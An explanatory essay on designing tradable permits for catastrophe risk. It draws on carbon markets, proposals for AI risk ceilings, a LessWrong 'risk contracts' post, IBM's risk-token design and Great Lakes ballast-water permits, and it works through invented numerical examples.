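# Tradable permits for catastrophe risk: designing a market in units of probability

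## How a permit market works when the unit is a chance of catastrophe

A tradable permit is a right to use up part of a limited total. A regulator sets the total, divides it into permits and requires all users to hold enough permits to cover their use. Holders may trade permits with one another. Governments have rationed air pollution, fishing grounds and river water this way. Tietenberg's *The Tradable Permits Approach to Protecting the Commons* cites a 1999 survey that found 75 applications in fisheries and nine in air pollution control.

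A few writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now propose something similar for the companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", systems. In the most far-reaching version, which has not been put into practice, a regulator would cap the total probability of an AI-caused catastrophe in a year, and developers would trade shares of that probability.

### The working parts

Economists call the pollution version cap-and-trade. In the European Union's Emissions Trading System, which opened in 2005, the cap limits the greenhouse gases that covered plants, airlines and ships may emit, and it falls every year. Each permit, called an allowance, gives the right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in another gas. Governments auction most allowances and give some to industry free, and firms can then trade them. The European Commission credits the system with helping to cut emissions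 from power and industry plants by about 47% between 2005 and 2023.

In the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS), a firm must file a report of the previous year's emissions, checked by an accredited verifier, by 31 March and surrender one allowance for every tonne by 30 September. A firm that surrenders too few pays €100 for each missing tonne, a figure that rises with inflation, and the authorities publish its name, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. The firm still owes the missing allowances after paying, as Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency warns in *Stationary Operators*. The American market in sulphur dioxide, the Acid Rain Program, has the same double penalty. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *How Do Emissions Trading Programs Work?* describes a fine per ton plus the surrender of an equal number of a later year's allowances.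 With a fine alone, any firm could pollute as much as it liked at €100 a tonne, so the system would put a price on emissions without capping them.

Permit trading can achieve the same total cut in pollution for less money than ordering every firm to cut by the same amount, because some firms have a higher marginal cost, meaning the cost of the next unit cut. Suppose one firm can remove another tonne for $20 while a second is paying $40 to remove its last one. If the first firm cuts one more tonne and sells its spare permit to the second for $30, the second can cut one tonne less. Each firm is $10 better off, and total pollution is unchanged. Firms can keep making such deals as long as their marginal costs differ. Each deal narrows the gap, because the seller moves on to more expensive cuts and the buyer drops its most expensive one. Trading stops when every firm's marginal cost equals the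 permit price, and at that point no other way of dividing the same total cut among the firms would be cheaper.

The result is a standard theorem of environmental economics, and Tietenberg notes a "rather remarkable corollary": in a competitive market, it holds however the regulator first distributes the permits. Whether the regulator auctions the permits or gives them away by any rule, they end up in the same hands. The first allocation therefore affects who gets rich but not who makes which cuts.

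### What the ceiling has to name

In a permit market for AI risk, the *risk ceiling* is the highest total probability of catastrophe that a regulator allows in a period. A *risk unit* is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, so a ceiling of 0.1% a year is 1,000 units. In the simplest version, a *permit* covers one unit. These units need more definition than a tonne of carbon dioxide, because "0.1%" is meaningless until someone specifies what counts as a catastrophe, over what period, and from which systems.

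Published definitions of catastrophic harm vary widely. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or over $1bn in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). A model liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, sets it at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1bn in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave 272 experts a scale on which catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100bn in losses. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of AI pacing rules, defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control.

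That expert panel's answers suggest how much the choice of definition matters. Assuming no new mitigations, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Spread evenly, 10% over five years is about 2.1% a year, or 21,000 units. A ceiling of 1,000 units would then require a 95% cut in a single kind of risk, even before counting the other 23. The panel's figures are weak evidence for the true level. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and their scale mixed deaths and dollars with intangible harms such as authoritarian lock-in. Still, a regulator who took the 0.1% figure from one definition of "catastrophe" and applied it to another would get a rule that nobody intended.

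The period a cap covers matters because small risks accumulate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping each company's existential risk at 1% per month, as judged by outside assessors. Gan treats such a figure as a hazard rate, which is the chance per month of the catastrophe given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year. A company that ran at that limit for twelve months would therefore have a 1 − e^(−0.12), or roughly 11%, chance of causing the catastrophe, which is more than a hundred times a ceiling of 0.1% a year.

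The 1% a month is also an allowance for one company. Each additional company would bring its own 1%, so a limit per company doesn't limit the total. After a meeting on risk tiers, AIGI (2025), an AI governance initiative at Oxford, noted that discussion tends to focus on each company's own process, while society accepts the risk from all of them together. The rules for a ceiling must therefore specify which systems count, including whether to count models that a company uses only internally and models that anyone can already download. The Future of Life Institute's bill would cover general-purpose systems whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that is at least easy to check.

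### Where a number could come from

Older industries already have numerical limits on risk. Government agencies commonly decide what risk is acceptable in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and firms must show that they meet the standard, according to CFG, a European think tank. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The one-in-a-million figure happens to equal one risk unit, though it measures the risk of a single death rather than of a catastrophe.

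Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collect these examples and ask whether AI should have similar limits. They distinguish compute thresholds, based on the amount of computation used to train a model; capability thresholds, based on what the model can do, such as give real help to someone building a biological weapon; and risk thresholds, which state how likely a given harm may be. They find risk thresholds the most principled of the three but the hardest to use, since estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and they advise companies to use them mainly as a guide for setting capability thresholds. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose the acceptable level of risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, likewise calls for structured public deliberation on acceptable failure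 rates and would not leave the choice to engineers.

In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by capabilities or by risk estimates. Capability thresholds are now the usual choice, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still urged Anthropic, whose framework it rated as comparatively detailed, to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

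No government appears to have adopted a numerical ceiling on the probability of an AI catastrophe as of late 2026, though the evidence for this is indirect. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues described existing thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. They also found no agreement on what good AI risk modelling looks like, even though the EU's code of practice requires "state of the art" methods. SB 53 sets a severity threshold for events but no limit on their probability. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, counted three states with laws on safety frameworks and complained that the federal government was regularly preventing model releases without specifying its criteria.

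### Three things a permit could cover

Even if a regulator settled on a ceiling, it would have to choose among three options for what a permit lets its holder do.

The most literal permit is a share of the annual risk ceiling. A developer with 500 permits could run systems whose *assessed risk* for the year totals 500 units, where assessed risk is the probability that the regulator's method assigns. The true risk may be higher or lower, and the developer's private estimate may differ from both. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes a version of this for use within one company. It treats a developer's risk tolerance as a "budget" to divide across capabilities, so a company that prioritizes coding skills might devote more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks. A permit market would let companies trade parts of such budgets.

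A second candidate is a compute allowance, the right to use a set amount of processing power. Most recent proposals are of this type. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs and let developers trade it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would cap only the compute that runs models for consumers, chiefly to reward efficiency. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a scenario, "Plan A", in which governments auction tradable permits to build computing hardware and robots. Compute is an attractive unit because data centres already meter and bill it by the hour. Its drawback, as Christoph writes, is that "Compute is not harm", so he would have independent evaluators adjust each developer's obligation according to its safeguards.

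The third is a right to train or release one model. It is the easiest to count, and it resembles an ordinary licence that the holder can sell. But it treats careful and reckless releases alike unless the regulator sorts the models first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar scheme in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems, though the authorisation is not for sale.

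### An invented market with three developers

The following numbers are made up, and chosen so that the sums come out evenly. Permits cover risk units. The ceiling is 1,000 units, or 0.1% a year. Without regulation, developer A would impose 800 units, B 500 and C 300, for a total of 1,600, so between them they must cut 600. (Adding the units up like this is very nearly right for chances so small, provided the risks are independent.)

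A developer could cut its assessed risk with better safeguards, more testing, a later release or a weaker model. Each unit cut costs more than the last. For simplicity, the example assumes that this marginal cost rises by a constant amount, which is $0.1m per unit for A and $0.2m for B and C. A's hundredth unit therefore costs $10m. Rising costs are plausible. In Gan's model, a given amount of safety knowledge halves the hazard, so the same effort that takes a system from 800 units to 400 would next take it only to 200.

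Each developer cuts its risk until its marginal cost reaches the permit price *p*, in millions of dollars. A therefore cuts *p*/0.1, or 10*p* units, and B and C cut 5*p* each. Together they cut 20*p* units, which must equal 600, so the price is $30m a unit. A cuts 300 units, and B and C cut 150 each. Each developer's total cost is the area under its marginal cost line, which is half the price times the number of units it cuts. That comes to $4.5bn for A and $2.25bn each for B and C, or $9bn in all.

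If the regulator had ordered each developer to cut 200 units, A would have spent $2bn and the other two $4bn each, for a total of $10bn.

| Developer | Unregulated risk (units) | Cost of cutting 200 | Cut with trading (units) | Cost with trading | Risk left (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | $2bn | 300 | $4.5bn | 500 |
| B | 500 | $4bn | 150 | $2.25bn | 350 |
| C | 300 | $4bn | 150 | $2.25bn | 150 |
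| Total | 1,600 | $10bn | 600 | $9bn | 1,000 |

A makes more than its share of the cuts, so somebody has to pay it. Suppose the regulator gives out permits free, 600 to A, 300 to B and 100 to C, which is what each would need after a cut of 200. A now has 100 more than it needs and sells 50 each to B and C for a total of $3bn. That reduces A's net cost to $1.5bn, while B and C each pay $3.75bn including their purchases. All three pay less than under the uniform order. If A instead gets 400 permits and B and C get 300 each, C becomes the seller, but the cuts stay the same. They also stay the same if the regulator auctions all 1,000 permits, but the developers then pay the government $30bn on top of the $9bn cost of the cuts, which partly explains why polluters prefer free permits.

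A tax of $30m a unit would produce the same result, but the regulator would have to know the cost lines to pick that figure. If it guessed $20m, the tax would bring cuts of only 400 units and leave the total at 1,200. With permits, the regulator fixes the quantity and lets the price move, unless it also limits the price.

Paying $30m to remove a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe makes sense only if avoiding the catastrophe is worth at least $30 trillion. Avoiding a human disaster on the largest scale may be worth more than that. But for an event that only just reaches SB 53's threshold of $1bn in damage, the expected loss from one unit is $1,000, and the same ceiling would be far too strict.

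The risk allowed under a yearly ceiling accumulates. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% in each year that begins without one, the chance of getting through ten years is 0.999^10, or about 99.0%. The cumulative risk is therefore about 1% over a decade, and it rises to about 9.5% over a century. A regulator who cares about the long run has to set the annual ceiling with this in mind or lower it over time.

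### Where AI differs from carbon

No instrument can measure the probability of a catastrophe. American power plants have monitors that measure their sulphur emissions continuously, and Tietenberg reports that with these monitors and stiff penalties, the programme reached 100% compliance. He also quotes a review of 31 fisheries with individual quotas, in which the catch stayed within the limit in only 24. The review attributed most of the failures to weak monitoring and enforcement. Regulators can at least weigh fish, whereas developer A's 800 units would have to be estimated with a model of how harm might come about, using test scores, incident records and expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on which kind of model suits which risk. Most existing models assume their parameters are independent, which they consider rarely justified.

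Experience would be slow to correct a bad estimate. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% if the true risk were at the ceiling, and still 90% if it were ten times the ceiling. At $30m a unit, a developer that argued its assessed risk down by 100 units would gain $3bn without making anything safer. Koessler and colleagues list the incentive to produce artificially low estimates among the main objections to risk thresholds, and a permit market gives that incentive a dollar value. The example also assumes that A knows what the next unit costs to remove, but, as Gan notes, nobody has measured how many units of hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

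This market would also have far fewer traders than the EU's, which covered 8,704 industrial and power installations, 393 aircraft operators and 3,313 shipping companies in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. The theorem about trading assumes that no one firm can move the price, but in the first allocation above, A is the only seller. A would profit most by selling about 67 permits instead of 100, which would raise the price to $33.3m and the total cost of the cuts to $9.1bn. That loss is fairly mild, and the ceiling still holds, which fits Tietenberg's view that market power in these schemes tends to raise costs more than it harms the resource. It would be harder to deal with a seller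 that would rather see its rivals stop work than collect their money, and with only three developers this is not a remote possibility.

The last difference is in penalties. EU countries fined 31 installation operators in 2024 for emitting more than their allowances covered, and each of those operators can buy the missing allowances later. A regulator could also fine a developer that held too few permits, if nothing had gone wrong. It could even collect the fine after a disaster near the bottom of the range, with 50 dead or $1bn lost, because courts would still be working and a large developer could pay. After an irreversible loss of human control, there may be no court, no developer and no later year in which to surrender the missing permits. A fine that nobody will be able to collect deters very little, so the regulator has to enforce the permit requirement before a developer takes the risk.

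## Risk contracts and risk tokens: early proposals to trade risk itself

In two older proposals, people buy and sell risk itself. One is a forum post about the destruction of the world. The other is an IBM design for controlling who may read secret documents, and its designers tested it in a simulation.

### The rules of a risk contract

*Risk Contracts* (SquirrelInHell, 2016), a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposed that people trade the right to endanger humanity much as firms trade the right to emit carbon dioxide. Anyone could run an experiment that might destroy the world if they held enough "risk budget" to cover the chance. The author called the idea "crackpot" and wrote it up in less than 35 minutes, but the rules are specific enough to test.

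In the post's example, a holder starts with a budget of 5 × 10^-12, or five chances in a trillion of destroying the world. For each action, the holder subtracts the probability that it will destroy the world, and the budget must never fall below zero. A holder who creates a new intelligent agent must give it some of the budget. Before transferring budget to anyone who will act independently, a holder must subtract the probability that the recipient will break the terms, and any breach counts as if the world had ended.

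The starting budget is five millionths of a risk unit, so a ceiling of 0.1% would cover 200 million such budgets. In the comments, the author suggested giving 10^-15 to every person alive in 2016. For about 7.5 billion people, that comes to a permanent total of 7.5 units.

### Paying for the buyer's failures

In the EU carbon market, a firm that sells an allowance has no stake in whether the buyer later complies. The deduction on transfer would give the seller a stake, but at a severe rate. In the invented market with three developers, A had 100 permits to spare and sold 50 each to B and C. With the deduction, selling 50 to B would leave A only 50 units to cover the chance that B breaks its terms. Because a breach counts as a catastrophe, that chance could be at most 50 in a million, or 0.005%, and A would then have nothing left to sell to C. Few companies are that reliable. The 31 operators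 fined in the EU in 2024, set against 8,704 installations, suggest a failure rate about 70 times higher.

A milder rule would charge A only for the extra risk from a breach. If B went back from 350 units to its unregulated 500, the extra risk would be 150 units, and the rule would charge A 1.5 units for a 1% chance of this. A could cover that and would still have a reason to prefer reliable buyers.

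SquirrelInHell mainly imagined the recipient as an AI that the budget holder builds. A builder has some control over whether its AI will keep the contract, whereas a seller of permits has no such control over a rival company.

### Why safety work grows with the square of the chain

Suppose an AI builds a successor, which builds another, and so on without end. SquirrelInHell assumes that each unit of safety work cuts the chance of a successor going wrong by a constant factor, such as a half. Each AI has to leave some of its risk budget for all the generations after it, so it passes on a fixed fraction of what it received, and the budgets shrink geometrically. Each generation therefore needs a constant amount more work than the last, and the total work grows with the square of the number of generations.

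For example, each AI could use half its risk budget to cover the chance that its successor breaks the terms, and pass the other half to that successor. The first successor's probability of breaking the terms must then be at most 2.5 × 10^-12. If it would certainly break them without safety work, that work must halve the probability 39 times. The second successor needs 40 halvings, the third 41 and the hundredth 138. At one unit of work per halving, ten generations take 435 units and a hundred take 8,850. The total risk never exceeds the original 5 × 10^-12, however long the chain becomes.

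That is surprisingly little work for safety without a time limit, and it depends entirely on the halving, an untested assumption that Gan's model shares. If there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that some flaw escapes every check, no amount of work will bring the first successor within its budget. The result also applies only to a chain without branches. If every AI built two successors, the number of AIs would double with each generation, and the total work would grow at least as fast.

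### What the commenters objected to

One commenter doubted that anyone could measure probabilities near 10^-12, especially when the danger comes from conflict, where it is unclear whether threatening an opponent makes the end of the world more or less likely. SquirrelInHell replied that reasonably certain upper bounds are enough. For example, a builder who knows how often a checking module misses a corrupted bit in an AI's source code can work out how many modules to install. If each module misses one error in 1,000 and they fail independently, four modules will all miss the same error once in a trillion times, which is within the budget. The author believed that rocket engineers use this method to decide how many spare components to carry, but admitted to being no expert on rockets.

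The example works because corrupted bits are common enough to count. To establish a bound of 5 × 10^-12 with 95% confidence from trials alone, a tester would need about 600 billion trials without a failure. Another participant objected that the real upper bound is nearly always the chance of something nobody has thought of, citing Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed although its calculated risk was low. The participant also warned that when a model is used to price risk, people take less of the risks it covers and often more of the risks it omits.

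This last point is the most serious for a permit market. At $30m a unit, a developer would profit from shifting risk from categories the regulator's method scores to ones it misses. Total assessed risk would stay at the ceiling while the true risk rose. SquirrelInHell's fallback argument was that any calculation is better than treating extinction risk as a taboo. That is a good reason to estimate the risk, but a weaker reason to let companies profit from the estimates.

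The commenter who raised the measurement problem also asked why anyone should have a risk budget at all. They argued that a person deciding whether to drive to the cinema weighs the pleasure against the danger, and a fixed budget can only make that person too cautious or too reckless. SquirrelInHell answered that this fails when many people act separately, since each might accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying the world for a huge personal gain. If 1,000 people did so independently, there would be a 63% chance of the world ending. The reply is convincing, and it is the usual argument for capping pollution, but it leaves open how large the budget should be.

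The same commenter argued that subtraction counts some risk twice. Someone who plays Russian roulette seven times with a six-chamber revolver, spinning the cylinder each time, uses up 7/6 of a budget of 1 but has only a 72% chance of dying. The seventh shot can kill only a player who has survived the first six, so it adds 5.6 percentage points to the risk as seen from the start, not 16.7. A player could also get a lower charge by declaring the seven rounds to be one event. SquirrelInHell accepted the arithmetic but called the effect negligible for small probabilities, which is correct for risks on the scale of the risk ceiling. The exact method for independent risks multiplies the chances of survival, and for risks that add up to 1,000 units it lowers the total by at most half a unit. For ten separate risks of 10% each, however, the charge under subtraction would be 100%, while the true combined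 risk is 65%.

### Does survival restore the budget?

The commenter's hardest objection was that the budget should refill over time. A trip to the cinema on Friday looks risky on Thursday, but by Saturday a person who came home safely has lost nothing and still has a whole future to risk. SquirrelInHell disagreed, arguing that the budget measures the share of all possible futures that the holder has spoiled, and surviving in one of them doesn't repair the others.

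The two views lead to different regulations. The table compares a lifetime budget of 10,000 units, or 1%, with two annual ceilings that both start at 1,000 units. It assumes that developers take 1,000 units of risk a year until the lifetime budget runs out, and that no catastrophe happens.

| Years survived | Lifetime budget: units left | Fixed ceiling: units allowed next year | Ceiling falling 10% a year: units allowed next year |
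|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 590 |
| 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 349 |
| 20 | 0 | 1,000 | 122 |
| 50 | 0 | 1,000 | 5 |

After ten safe years, the lifetime budget allows no further risk, however valuable the next system might be, while the fixed ceiling still allows as much as it did in the first year. The commenter is right that the fixed ceiling makes sense for someone deciding in year 11, since the old risks are past and the new ones are no worse than before. But measured from the start, the total risk under a fixed ceiling is about 4.9% over 50 years, so a regulator who wants to keep the total below 1% can't renew the full allowance after every safe year.

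The budget also cannot refill after every action. If a 1% budget refilled daily, a developer could use all of it every day, and would then have a 97% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. An annual ceiling is a budget that refills once a year.

The falling ceiling is a workable compromise. Its allowances add up to 10,000 units over unlimited time, the same as the lifetime budget, but they never run out. Its weakness is political, because in every later year someone can correctly argue that the risks already survived are no reason to allow less now.

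### A market in leaked secrets

SquirrelInHell described risk contracts as an internal currency for making decisions. Nine years earlier, IBM researchers had designed a risk market with a literal internal currency. They took the idea of a risk token from a 2004 report that JASON, a secretive panel of scientific advisers, wrote for the US Department of Defense.

The JASON panel thought that the rules on classified documents kept useful information from people who needed it. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the panel wanted the government to decide how many secrets the country could accept losing each year, and then to share information more widely until risk was "increased to its tolerable maximum (but no higher)". A tradable cap on AI risk would have a similar effect, whether or not the regulator intended it. In the invented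 market, the developers use all 1,000 units because any spare permit is worth money to somebody.

JASON also proposed judging each act of access, not just the document. Reading a file once on a secure screen is less risky than taking away a paper copy, as The Washington Times (2004) reported. One token would represent the risk of giving an average person with Secret clearance screen-only access to one document for one day. In *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007) object that JASON gave no way to calculate how many tokens other kinds of access should require, and they supply a formula.

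They define risk as the value of the information multiplied by the probability of a leak. That probability combines the chance that the reader gives in to temptation and the chance of a slip of the tongue. Temptation depends on the document's sensitivity level *d* and the reader's clearance level *c*. In their worked example, the temptation index is *T* = 10^(*d* − *c*) / (11 − *d*), and an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^(3 − *T*)), converts it into a probability. A reader with level 5 clearance would leak a level 5 document with a probability of 5.6%, a level 6 document with 27% and a level 7 document almost certainly. The assumed value of a document also rises tenfold with each level, so the price of access rises steeply.

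These probabilities are guesses, not estimates from counted leaks. Cheng and colleagues concede this, but answer that all decisions about access are guesses. Even the most trusted person reading the least sensitive document gets a probability of 4.7%, about one leak in every 21 readings, because the curve starts there. Cheng and colleagues firmly require only that a higher index gets a higher probability, which is enough to rank two requests. But a market treats one dangerous access as equal to a definite number of safer ones, and a ranking can't supply that number.

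In *Trading in Risk*, Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007) described how a market in risk tokens would work. Security officers periodically issue single-use tokens, each representing the same amount of expected harm, with the total limited by the organisation's tolerance for risk. An employee who wants a document asks the system for its price in tokens, which may be infinite. An employee without enough tokens can request a safer form of access or buy more from colleagues in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post prices, as on a stock exchange. Employees pay in "corporate dollars", and their wages depend partly on how well they do.

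The researchers then simulated an organisation with made-up documents, benefits and risks, since they had no real data on breaches. The auction used about 92–95% of the risk allowance. When managers instead divided the tokens in advance, with no trading, employees used only about 15%. Many had too few tokens to buy anything, while others had tokens they couldn't use. The simulation probably exaggerates the gap, because its employees had to request documents in a fixed order and couldn't skip one they had too few tokens for. The same problem could still arise with AI, because half the permits needed for a release are no use to a developer.

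Molloy and colleagues also compared the market with a conventional system of clearance levels. The conventional system produced larger benefits but much more harm, and was more likely to end in a net loss. They then tested adding a limit on the risk of any single access, which prevented the worst losses but didn't guarantee a gain. An AI regulator might want such a limit, since a ceiling on total risk alone would let one developer buy every permit and use them all on one very dangerous system.

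The simulation barely addresses the hardest part of the problem, which is getting reliable risk estimates. It kept every estimate within one standard deviation of the true risk, and nobody in it could argue an estimate down. Molloy and colleagues write of their limit on tokens that "The bound will be there even if the risk calculations are not accurate". The number of tokens does stay bounded, but if the estimates are ten times too low, the expected harm is ten times what the organisation meant to accept.

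### Who estimates the risk

Holders of a risk contract estimate their own risk and promise to do so conservatively. This might work for an AI whose builder has made it honest, but a company is a poor judge of its own risk when it saves money with every unit it leaves out. One participant in the debate suggested bringing in outsiders who would bear part of the loss if their estimates were wrong, as reinsurers do for insurers. That liability, like a fine, would be no use if the catastrophe ended the world.

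In IBM's design, employees judge how much a document would help them, which they know best, while the system calculates the risk. Molloy and colleagues assume that the security officer in charge of the risk assessments is a "trusted, honest, rational employee". An AI regulator could copy this division of work by letting developers decide what a permit is worth to them but not how many they need. However, the regulator would have less information and control than the organisation in IBM's design, which owns the documents, sets the clearances, logs every access and pays its employees. The organisation can therefore charge more to an employee who is stockpiling tokens, or cut their wages. A regulator has to get much of its evidence about a system from the developer that built it.

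## Permits for the probability of a species invasion in the Great Lakes

Regulating ships in the Great Lakes is more like regulating AI than protecting IBM's secrets from leaks is, because the danger comes from other people's property and nobody can see it happen. In *Tradeable risk permits to prevent future introductions of invasive alien species* (2005), the Michigan State University economists Horan and Lupi proposed a market in which ships entering the Great Lakes would hold permits for the probability that their ballast water starts an invasion by a foreign species. The regulator would cap the total.

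### Why nobody can meter an invasion

Ships carry ballast water in their hulls to stay stable. Crews pump it in or out as the cargo changes, and small organisms travel with it. In a companion paper, *Economic Incentives for Controlling Trade-Related Biological Invasions in the Great Lakes*, Horan and Lupi count at least 145 alien species that have arrived since the 1830s. Biologists blame commercial shipping for more than 60% of those that have arrived since 1960. Only about a tenth of all the arrivals are suspected of doing any damage, but Michigan's environment department expected one of them, the zebra mussel, to cost $5bn over a decade.

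Permits for actual releases of invasive species would be useless, because the regulator could never count the releases. A monitor in a power plant's chimney can record emissions continuously, but most ships release no invaders, and the rest release a few tiny organisms into a very large lake. By the time anyone notices a new population, there is no way to tell which ship brought it.

The harm also doesn't grow with the quantity released. Once a species has established itself, a second arrival of the same species adds almost nothing to the damage, and as far as Horan and Lupi knew, nobody had ever eradicated a Great Lakes invader. The damage therefore depends mainly on whether the first invasion happens. Since this is a yes-or-no event, like the loss of control over an AI system, any limit has to apply to its probability.

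The rule in force at the time shows how a simpler measure can miss a major source of risk. From 1993, ships with ballast had to exchange it in the open ocean, so that salt water replaced fresh. Captains could skip the exchange if it was unsafe, and the rule exempted ships that declared no ballast, even though their tanks still held tons of sludge. Lovell and Stone (2005), in *The Economic Impacts of Aquatic Invasive Species*, report that ships declaring no ballast made up about 90% of inbound traffic and together appeared to pose the greatest risk of new introductions.

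### From precautions to a probability

Horan and Lupi replace a meter with a model. The regulator records a ship's characteristics and precautions, and the model converts them into a probability. The number of permits a ship needs depends on this assessed risk rather than on what it actually releases. Warolin (2003), in *The Economics of Aquatic Nuisance Species Prevention in the Great Lakes*, a master's paper from the same research project, calls this a "risk proxy". It could include the origin of the ballast water, the cleanliness of the tanks, the length of the voyage and the use of treatment equipment. Each extra item should improve the estimate, but someone has to collect and check it. Water-quality markets already worked this way, with farmers earning credit for pollution cuts that regulators estimated from farming practices.

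Warolin also considered permits for the volume of ballast water. Volume is easier to measure, but limiting it could make ships unsafe, and the ships willing to pay most for permits would not necessarily pose the lowest risk of an invasion.

In the companion paper, the probability that one ship starts an invasion by one species is

*q* = β × *k* × (1 − *e*₁) × (1 − *e*₂) × (1 − *e*₃).

Here *k* is the chance that the ship brings the species in if it takes no precautions, and *k* is proportional to the ship's ballast capacity. β is the chance that a released species establishes itself. The three *e* terms are the fractions of the risk removed by exchanging ballast at sea, heating it and filtering it.

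Horan and Lupi set β at 10%, so a hypothetical ship with *k* = 0.4% would have a *q* of 0.04%, or 400 in a million, without precautions. Exchanging three-quarters of its ballast would reduce *q* to 100 in a million. The finest filter in the model, which stops 95% of one target species, would instead reduce *q* from 400 to 20 in a million. The owner can compare the cost of each method with the price of the permits it saves, and the regulator doesn't need to know which method is cheaper for that ship.

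Ship operators get no credit for a precaution that the formula leaves out, however well it works. The calculation also depends on knowing what the crew actually did. Horan and Lupi assume that the regulator can monitor this perfectly, but admit that in practice operators may have reasons to misreport it.

### Combining the ships

The lakes escape a given species in a given year only if no ship starts an invasion. Ship *i* avoids starting one with probability 1 − *q*ᵢ. If the ships' risks are independent, the probability that all of them avoid it is the product of these terms, written Π(1 − *q*ᵢ). The total risk is whatever remains:

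*P* = 1 − Π(1 − *q*ᵢ).

The regulator picks a target, Φ, and requires *P* ≤ Φ for each species that it wants to keep out.

Horan and Lupi assume that each ship's chance of causing an invasion is independent of the others'. They argue that releases from different ships are so small, and the lakes so large, that two groups of organisms would be unlikely to meet and help each other survive. They also focus on fast-growing species that can spread from a single release. There is less reason to assume independence for AI systems that share methods or training data.

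The formula has an awkward consequence for trading. Suppose that there are only two ships, with risks of 10% and 30%. The total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. If the first ship cuts its risk by one percentage point, the total falls by only 0.7 points, because there is a 30% chance that the second ship starts an invasion anyway. If the second ship makes the same cut, the total falls by 0.9 points. In general, the effect of a small change in one ship's risk equals the probability that no other ship starts an invasion:

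∂*P*/∂*q*ᵢ = Π(1 − *q*ₖ), taken over every ship *k* except *i*.

The least-cost plan would therefore spend up to nine-sevenths as much to cut another point of risk at the second ship as at the first. Under a single permit price, both ships would cut until another point cost each of them the same, so the second ship, which is riskier, would cut too little.

Horan and Lupi recognised that a perfect scheme would need prices specific to each ship and a separate type of permit for every species, since some invaders do more damage than others. They judged this too cumbersome to run. Their practical version has one type of permit, for the probability of introducing any of the species, and ships trade it one for one.

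### A unit that adds up

Three years later, Feng and Hennessy (2008), in *Least-cost tradeable risk permit scheme*, showed that part of the difficulty came from the choice of unit. They argued that ships should trade in the logarithm of their probability of success, where success means not starting an invasion. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so the formula for total risk becomes

−ln(1 − *P*) = Σ −ln(1 − *q*ᵢ).

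A ship with risk *q* would then need −ln(1 − *q*) permits, and the regulator would issue −ln(1 − Φ) in total. If the risks are independent, the total risk can't exceed Φ however the ships trade. A single permit price is now enough as well. In the example, cutting risk by one percentage point saves the riskier ship nine-sevenths as many permits as it saves the other, which is the ratio needed for the least-cost plan. Measured this way, risk is like carbon dioxide emissions in that only the total matters, not who produces it.

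The yearly hazard of 0.12 in Gan's model of AI pacing rules is the same kind of sum, taken over months instead of ships.

If two ships each have an independent 10% risk of causing an invasion, their combined risk is 19%, not 20%. If one sells permits for five percentage points to the other, their risks become 5% and 15%. The permits still add up to 20%, but the combined risk rises to 19.25%. Measuring permits in log units, −ln(1 − risk), avoids this problem. Each ship then starts with 0.105, for a total of 0.211. If one sells 0.05 to the other, their risks become about 5.4% and 14.4%, and the combined risk stays at 19%.

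For two risks of 0.05% each, the simple sum is 0.1%, or 1,000 in a million, and the exact total is 999.75 in a million. The table shows how many permits one source of risk would need under each method.

| Probability of causing the event | Permits if one permit = one in a million | Permits in log units (millionths) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | 500.1 | 0.025% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,050 | 0.5% |
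| 10% | 100,000 | 105,361 | 5.4% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 693,147 | 39% |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | no finite number | – |

For an AI risk ceiling of 1,000 units, the correction is far smaller than any plausible error in the estimates. It would begin to matter if regulators assessed single systems at 10% or more, but they presumably would not sell permits for systems that risky. The simple sum is also useful because the total risk can never exceed it, whether or not the risks are independent.

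### What the simulations found

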